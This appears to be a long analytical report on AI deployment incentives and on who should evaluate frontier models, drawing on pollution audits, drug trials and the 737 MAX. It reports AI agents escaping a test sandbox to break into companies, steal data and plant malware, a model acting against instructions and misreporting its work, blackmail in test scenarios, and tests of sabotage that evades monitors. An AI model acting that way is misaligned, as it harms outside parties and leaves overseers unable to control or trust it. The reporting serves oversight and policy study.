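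The argument also assumes that the public sees something close to what developers have. If a developer keeps much stronger models for its own use, everyone else is adapting to outdated technology. This is a good reason to ship models, and a serious objection to any plan to build superintelligence in private and then reveal it.

The steps between releases may not stay small, however. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had warned in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that an AI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. If that happens, what developers learn from one release will apply less well to the next, and they will have less time to apply it.

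### How sales affect the release decision

A commercial developer can have a reason to ship too early even if its staff are honest and estimate the risks perfectly. In an invented example, a two-month delay would cost a developer $500 million in profit and its customers $200 million in lost benefits, but it would also remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The delay would prevent $1 billion of expected damage at a cost of $700 million, so it would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

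But the developer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, so its own expected loss from an accident is only $200 million (1% of $20 billion). Because it would lose $500 million by waiting, a developer that considers only its own losses would ship the model.

Competition gives a developer more reason to release a risky model. If a rival is about to release an equally risky one, waiting prevents less of the danger and loses more customers. Each developer can reason this way about the others. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make it change its plans for continuous deployment.

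It is harder to show that any particular release sped up the race. Bloomberg reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI claimed the model beat Anthropic's most powerful one on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The two companies are clearly competing, but the timing may be a coincidence.

In a clearer example, one company's discovery spread to others by accident. OpenAI's long-running model, against instructions, published an improved method for a public contest in training small language models. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, but other contestants had already seen them, and six successive record-breaking entries cited the method. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

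After that discovery, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. If it had published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), it couldn't have withdrawn the faulty version, and people could have kept running it indefinitely. Learning from use is most valuable when the developer can act on what it learns, so iterative deployment is a weaker argument for releasing weights than for selling access through an API.

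Critics also worry that product work absorbs staff who would otherwise study safety. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* quotes a former OpenAI employee saying that "people who like to do research are being forced to do product". The employee was explaining why researchers were leaving for Thinking Machines Lab, where about 20 of the first 30 staff came from OpenAI. This is weak evidence for the worry, because it is one anonymous comment about research in general rather than safety, and Thinking Machines Lab also wants to combine research with products.

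The two kinds of work also overlap. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as safety research, although it also makes the model easier to sell. Any commercial developer is likely to fund and staff research like that, but research on dangers no customer has encountered yet is easier to put off until after the next launch.

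### Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

Safe Superintelligence planned to avoid these pressures by selling nothing until it had built superintelligence, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever has since moved towards the other developers' view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now put more weight on deploying AI incrementally, because people find very powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. He said that any plan would include gradual release, even one that aimed straight for superintelligence, but he still saw an advantage in staying out of day-to-day market competition.

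Sutskever's change of opinion matters because he had more reason than most to defend the original plan, but it is still only an opinion. His company hasn't released a model or published its research, so outsiders can't tell whether having no customers has made its work any safer.

LawZero avoids part of the funding problem because Scientist AI, which is meant to monitor other companies' agents, may not need to match the most capable commercial models at every task. LawZero's public funding from Canada and Germany could pay for a lot of research, though it is small compared with the billions Safe Superintelligence has raised.

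LawZero will also need deployers if its system is to be useful. Somebody has to connect Scientist AI to real agents and find out how often it misses a dangerous action or blocks a harmless one. A non-profit can do that without selling a product to the public.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A developer can harm outsiders without selling them anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that one of the models involved was already public and another was still in testing. They say the agents were looking for the test answers, while METR, which later investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

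The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The same day, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, which reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since staff had regained access. That statement covered internal use of one model, while the break-in happened during a test, and a developer has to contain its models in both settings.

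OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Freedman and Hadfield report that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody detected the break-ins at the time.

A similar problem arose at OpenAI during training on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

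Safe Superintelligence could have an accident like these without ever having a customer, because it also has to train and test its models. A ban on shipping would not have prevented any of these incidents unless it had also stopped the training and testing. Commercial pressure may still have contributed to them. A company in a hurry to release a model might build its test environments carelessly, and the accounts don't rule that out.

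### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. The model sometimes went ahead with work without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

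Another improvement was that the model was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. Mint describes OpenAI as having to choose between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. According to Jain, the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

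So a developer that depends on sales can hold back a nearly finished model, even when its main rival is about to go public. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1. The decision also came after a summer of embarrassing incidents, so another one would have been especially damaging.

The kind of fault matters too. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so in that case the safer choice was also better for sales. Safety and sales conflicted with GPT-4o in 2025, because users liked the flattering model, and OpenAI shipped it despite its testers' unease. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI may have become more careful between them, as it had promised. A better test would be a model that customers love but that endangers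 people who don't use it. The public would also need to know about the models that OpenAI considered holding back but then released.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. The commitment became its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

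The new policy relies on regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, the author expects these documents to have some influence on the company, but concludes that the arrangement rests on trust because Anthropic can change them at any time.

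There is a serious argument for the change. If a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the pause may achieve little. But the same reasoning makes each developer's restraint depend on everyone else's, and in this case it led Anthropic to change a written commitment. The change doesn't show that Anthropic has since released a model it would otherwise have held back.

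It also doesn't show that shipping was the cause. A developer with no customers would face the same choice if it wanted to stay at the frontier, although it would have no sales to lose by pausing. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, only a developer with a significant lead would ever have to pause, so none would have to when the leaders were close together.

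## Should the developer that builds a model also evaluate it?

A promise to hold back a dangerous model is only as reliable as the tests that measure the danger. At the largest developers, the company's own staff do most of that testing. They know the model better than anyone else, but they work for a company that profits if the model passes.

### Why developers need to test their own models

Developers need test results long before they have a finished model to share. A model changes throughout training, so staff have to test intermediate versions to check whether a new reward has made it deceptive, or whether it has become good enough at hacking to need tighter containment. An outside evaluator who starts two weeks before release is too late to help with that.

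Some tests also need equipment and skills that few outsiders have. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, its staff tried to retrain them into a serious aid for biological or cyber attacks, to see whether someone else could. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the infrastructure for such large experiments is not commonly available outside the major developers.

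The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, argues that outside assessments can complement but not replace internal safety work, because internal teams know their systems so well. That view is expected from an industry body, but the point about knowledge is hard to dispute. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) also gives developers the main responsibility for testing the systems they build. It says the companies that build applications should test how people use them, and that governments and civic groups are often best placed to study effects on society.

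### The conflict of interest

The developer gains from a favourable result and controls almost everything that could affect that result. It chooses the test, the version of the model, the tools and the time limit, and decides whether to run the test again and what to publish. Thurnherr and colleagues find a conflict of interest in designing a test, running it and interpreting the result. They argue that how much the conflict matters depends on how serious the risk is and whether outsiders can verify the work.

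A high score on a mathematics test helps to sell a model, while a low score on a test of weapons knowledge can spare its developer a delay or expensive safeguards. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to get the model's best performance in mathematics, and much less reason to do so for weapons. Outsiders may not notice a half-hearted attempt, because the score is the same whether the model lacks an ability or the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out.

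OpenAI's published advice goes against this incentive. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls it a measurement failure if a test of ability leaves out tools or computing time that would have let the model do better. It cites cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which letting models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest token limit. The advice is sound, but outsiders would need to see OpenAI's internal tests to know how consistently the company follows it.

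### Bias without dishonesty

A team can publish an inflated score even if every member is honest. Suppose a new model's true success rate on a set of tasks is 70%. The team could reasonably test it in five ways, using different tools, time limits or instructions. Each set-up produces a score of 70% on average, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the team tries all five and publishes the best result, the published score will average about 73.5%.

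To see why, call the largest of the five errors M. The chance that M is below some value x is the chance that a single error is below x, raised to the fifth power. Under that distribution, M averages 1.163 standard deviations, or about 3.5 points (1.163 × 3). The published score will be too low only if all five errors are negative, which has a 1 in 32 chance (0.5^5).

| Set-ups tried | Average inflation if the team publishes the best |
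|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Set-ups that use the same questions probably share some of their errors, and if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation from five set-ups falls to about 2.5 points. The calculation also assumes that every set-up is right on average and has the same spread. A normal distribution fits poorly for scores close to 0% or 100%, where there is little room for error on one side.

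The team can get a biased score without trying five set-ups. Suppose it runs one test and publishes the result if it is above 70%. If the result is lower, the team assumes something went wrong, repeats the test and publishes the second result. Half the time, it publishes a first score that is 2.4 points too high on average. The other half of the time, it publishes an unbiased second score, so published scores are 1.2 points too high on average. Checking disappointing results is good practice, but checking them more carefully than pleasing ones creates this bias.

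The team could remove the bias by choosing one set-up before seeing any results or by publishing the average of all five. Averaging would also reduce the standard deviation of the error to about 1.3 points.

An error of a few points is realistic. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it. OpenAI told her that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's reported rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The reported score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The Next Web thought the changes mostly favoured Astra, but two Anthropic scores on a health test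 went up.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation: scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. Outsiders can't tell which explanation fits Astra, because they haven't seen the runs OpenAI left out.

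### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The choice of set-up can also affect a score far more than random error does. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its maker, ARC Prize, tested Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

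The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must choose what to write in its notes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for managing long tasks. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

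| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are genuine. ARC Prize produced them itself, from the same model, and labelled them clearly. The lower score is right for comparing Astra with other companies' models under equal conditions. The higher one measures what Astra can do with software that OpenAI's customers can also use. If the games had tested a dangerous ability, the higher score would be more important, because a criminal could use the same software.

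Astra's scores became misleading when people compared them with scores from a different set-up. OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. The Next Web made the same comparison but later corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI's choice of 99.9% is also a small example of the best-of-five problem. The six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3%, and the highest came from the third-highest effort setting. A draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort. A difference of about a point doesn't matter in practice here, but it could if a model were close to a safety threshold.

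The same test shows how useful a developer's knowledge can be. Two months earlier, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that Sol did so badly at simple games, and looked through records of its play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. When the staff preserved that reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

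An outsider might have taken much longer to find that problem. But the staff went looking because the score was embarrassingly low, and they might not have done so if it had been surprisingly high. This risk is greater in safety testing, where everyone at the company hopes to see a model that never misbehaves.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

Having a rival test a model is one way to combine a developer's expertise with some independence. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models. They used the ordinary APIs, with some outer safety filters relaxed, and published their results on the same day in August.

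*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested four OpenAI models alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the most laborious part, a version of Claude posed as a user in long invented conversations, many of them about extreme situations. Another Claude model scored the replies, usually without being told which model had written them. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The team also used hand-built scenarios that gave a model a reason to blackmail someone, and tested whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor detecting it.

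OpenAI (2025) tested how well the two Claude models obeyed a deployer's instructions despite pushback from a user, resisted jailbreaks, and answered factual questions. It also tested them for scheming, which means secretly working against what people want.

| Test | Run by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
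| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
| Deployer's instructions against a user's | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more false statements |
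| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact ranking, and their test set-ups could have skewed the scores. Anthropic had built its main harness for Claude, which meant OpenAI's models had to write their tool requests as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own system. This almost certainly caused the clear tool-use mistakes that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions by replaying, unchanged, conversations that people had written to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Claude may have scored well partly because nobody had looked for its own weaknesses.

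Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluations of each other's models show little sign of bias, although rivals have an interest in finding fault. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better, a finding that is more believable because it didn't help Anthropic. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, so both had a reason to be fair.

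The exercise revealed less new information than one might hope. OpenAI said the problems Anthropic found generally matched ones OpenAI was already working on, though it valued tests of less familiar behaviour, such as models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. All the models were already on sale, so the results couldn't affect the decision to release them. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They think developers publishing their tests for anyone to run is more practical.

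### What holds outside evaluators back

Outside evaluators still get little time with models. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra. OpenAI gave outsiders several weeks for gpt-oss, but they reviewed OpenAI's tests rather than running their own.

A few days may be enough to run a prepared test but not to check whether the score is valid. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the model's work and stopped counting passes that relied on exploiting shortcuts. An evaluator without time for that review would have reported the higher figure.

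Outsiders also may not know which settings a model needs, as OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 showed, or which problems staff noticed during training. The developer could tell them, but then it would be helping to direct the evaluation of its own model. OpenAI already gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models and asks those testing capabilities to include a run with Codex. That is sensible for measuring ability, provided the evaluator can also try things the developer hasn't suggested.

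Developers worry about leaks, with some reason. An evaluator may need an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, which would be valuable to competitors and criminals. Evaluators also risk losing secrets, because a developer could keep and train on private test questions sent through its API. OpenAI says it offers testing without data retention where an evaluator needs it.

The most serious weakness is that evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form, and that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Developers may also control what an evaluator can publish. An evaluator has to consider whether a harsh report will prevent it from getting access to the next model.

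Money can create the same problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the result, but a firm that depends on such contracts still wants more of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that developers pay into a compulsory shared fund and that a committee choose the evaluator. Developers would still pay for evaluations but could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

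A developer's funding can also compromise an outside test before anyone runs it. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI, when other leading models scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the test and apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding until the day of o3's announcement. Readers who assumed the test was independent lacked a fact they needed, though the funding doesn't show that the score was wrong.

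An evaluator can be biased even if it has no wish to please a client. Some companies sell training data to developers and also rank their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes a simulation of two such companies, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of their staff. Each company wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. Both companies then judged the two models on about 800 new questions. The GPT-4o company preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while the Claude company preferred that model 39% of the time. This gap arose without cheating or leaked questions, because each company favored answers that resembled its own. The real effect could be smaller, since human experts may be less consistent in their tastes than a single AI model.

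### Running a test and checking how someone ran it

Outsiders can make a developer's evaluation more trustworthy without repeating all of it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes independent testing, in which outsiders use their own methods, from confirmation, in which they examine what the developer did. Confirmation can mean rerunning some of the developer's tests, reviewing their design, or checking whether the results support the developer's conclusion.

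These checks catch different mistakes. Rerunning a test can expose a programming error or a score that depends on the exact wording of a question. A design review might find that a test meant to measure weapons knowledge measures general biology instead, but it would miss the programming error. A review of the conclusion can catch a developer treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but it relies on documents that the developer wrote.

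OpenAI chose a design review for gpt-oss. Outside reviewers saw test results and details of how staff had retrained the models. OpenAI changed the final process in response to some of their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. In October 2025, Anthropic had METR review its argument that its deployed models posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, alongside METR's review and an internal one.

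Checking a developer's tests is quicker than testing from scratch and needs less equipment, but the checker tends to adopt the developer's idea of what could go wrong. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in April 2025 did not include one for sycophancy, so checking them would not have shown whether the model was sycophantic. Independent testing is better at finding such omissions, while checking is better at finding selective reporting, as long as the checker can see every run, including unpublished ones.

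### Which tests belong with whom

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest two steps for deciding who should develop a test. They would first identify who has the expertise, classified information, model access and money it requires. They would then choose among those candidates based on who would be quickest, who is independent enough for the seriousness of the risk, and whether a public body could detect a bad test, since a conflict of interest matters less if the work is easy to verify.

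They apply this to three examples. They recommend that government bodies develop tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. They recommend that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps require developers to produce tests that others can verify, for studies of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge. They recommend the same for tests of cyber misuse that need only ordinary access to a model.

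Their criteria are for developing tests, but most work equally well for deciding who should run one. The table extends them to the other tests discussed above.

| Test | Who should run it | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate versions during training | The developer, because nobody else is there in time | Outsiders with access to the full record of runs |
| Detailed help with biological weapons | A government body | A second government team with clearance |
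| Help with unclassified biology, and cyber misuse | Several outside groups, as well as the developer | Each group can rerun part of another's work |
| Retraining an open-weight model to be dangerous | The developer, unless an outsider has the equipment | Outside experts, before the developer publishes the weights |
| Comparisons between companies' models | An outside body, using one standard set-up and each developer's preferred one | Anyone, if the body publishes its methods |
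| Failures in a particular product | The deployer | Outside specialists, such as pharmacists for a hospital assistant |

Developers would still do most of the testing under this division, because most tests happen during training. But they would lose sole control over the tests that matter most to people outside the company, such as those for weapons. For the tests they keep, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to register some of their safety tests in advance. If a developer had to submit its set-up before seeing any results, it could no longer try five set-ups and publish the best result without someone noticing. Registration takes little effort and reveals few secrets, but it works only if the developer also has to report the tests that went badly.

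## What other industries show about self-assessment and paid auditors

Developers that test their own models have a reason to be lenient, and so do outside evaluators if developers choose and pay them. Factories, drug companies, aircraft makers and nuclear regulators dealt with versions of both problems long before AI developers did, and a randomised trial has tested a remedy for factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

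The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections were seen as failing. A plant that could cause heavy pollution had to hire an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

Under the rules, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

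*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned about half to new rules, which made four changes.

| Change | How it worked | Purpose |
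|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor by lot, and the plant had to use it | Plants could no longer shop for a lenient auditor |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year | The fee covered the measurements and didn't depend on pleasing the plant |
| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced, typically about ten days later | False readings could come to light |
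| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Accurate auditors earned more |

If each reading has an independent one-in-five chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of them is re-checked.

The researchers also had the colleges re-check some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The re-checks found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

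Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of smoke readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the new system.

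About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

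The regulator's penalties probably explain why pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or had their utilities cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants between the limit and 1.5 times the limit. Once auditors reported truthfully, the dirtiest plants therefore had a much stronger reason to cut pollution than plants slightly over the limit.

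### Which change deserves the credit

In the trial, the four changes together reduced false reports and pollution, but the sample was too small to measure the effect of each one separately.

Of the individual changes, pay for accuracy has the best evidence. It began a year after the others. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have contributed. The evidence for re-checks is weaker. Auditors under the old rules reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been re-checked.

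No result isolates the effect of random assignment or of central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because re-checks alone do little if a reputation for leniency still wins business, and auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. The argument is convincing, but the trial did not test it.

According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat began assigning auditors randomly across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice in the assignment. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but leave the audit fee to later guidelines. If the fee is too low to cover the cost of measurements, randomly assigned auditors could skip them.

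AI evaluation has a similar conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that under several current proposals for licensed private verifiers, developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. Re-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second evaluator can test exactly the same model if the developer keeps that version available.

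The evaluators would also need to agree on what to measure. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges followed the same procedures and compared their readings with legal limits. Two honest evaluators can get very different scores for the same AI model if they use different harnesses, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. Paying evaluators for accuracy while nobody knows the right answer would reward them for agreeing with one another and could penalise one who found a new danger.

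Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat's trial involved 42 audit firms in its first year, but far fewer organisations can test whether a frontier model helps with biological weapons. Choosing randomly between two or three of them would add little independence. A yearly audit would also miss a model that its developer replaced after eleven weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when it takes time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI, because the evaluator could follow one developer through several models.

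### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, so they resemble a developer that tests its own model more closely than Gujarat's factories do. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reports the differences as risk ratios, where 1 means a finding is equally common in both groups and 1.27 means it is 27% more common in sponsored studies.

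| Finding | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product works well | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of independent studies found that a product worked well, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64% of sponsored ones did. Cochrane rates the evidence for this finding as moderate and the evidence on conclusions as low. The harms figure is too uncertain to show a difference either way.

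The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of those patients. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The usual checks therefore don't explain why the sponsored studies were more favourable.

Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor could influence a study, from the choice of question to selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Andreas Lundh, the review's lead author, told ScienceNordic when discussing an earlier edition that a company can slant a trial by testing its new drug against an older one that doctors no longer use as the standard treatment, or against a low dose of a rival. *Pitfalls and Safeguards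 in Industry-Funded Research* cites work by Rochon and colleagues on trials with unequal doses, most of which used the higher dose for the manufacturer's own drug. Such a trial could be unfair even if it were properly blinded.

Some of the difference could also have an innocent explanation. A 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues suggested that companies may choose to fund trials of drugs they already think are better. This seems less likely to explain all of the difference, given the evidence on statins, which lower cholesterol. In trials comparing a statin directly with another drug, *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that sponsorship was the main factor associated with the results. Two rival statins can't each be better than the other, although each company could choose the comparison it expected to win.

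AI evaluations also risk unfair comparisons. Many reports on GPT-6 Astra compared models tested on the same benchmark with different harnesses, which is similar to comparing two drugs at unequal doses. An outside reviewer who only confirms that a developer ran its test correctly could miss this, as the standard checks did in drug trials.

The size of the bias in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI testing. Drug trials can count outcomes that matter in themselves, such as deaths, while many AI tests produce scores with an uncertain connection to real harm. A drug also stays the same for decades, and many hospitals and universities can run another trial of it. An AI model may be off the market before an independent group has finished testing it. And because AI developers want high scores on some tests and low scores on others, their results can't all be corrected in the same direction.

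### Boeing's 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of its work. At Boeing, more than a thousand employees had authority to check designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. These employees had to apply the government's rules to aircraft made by the company that paid them.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The FAA eventually delegated approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The software relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down repeatedly when that sensor failed. This contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

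A US House committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that airline pilots would respond within about four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the simulator result. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. Some of the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key engineers working on certification did not.

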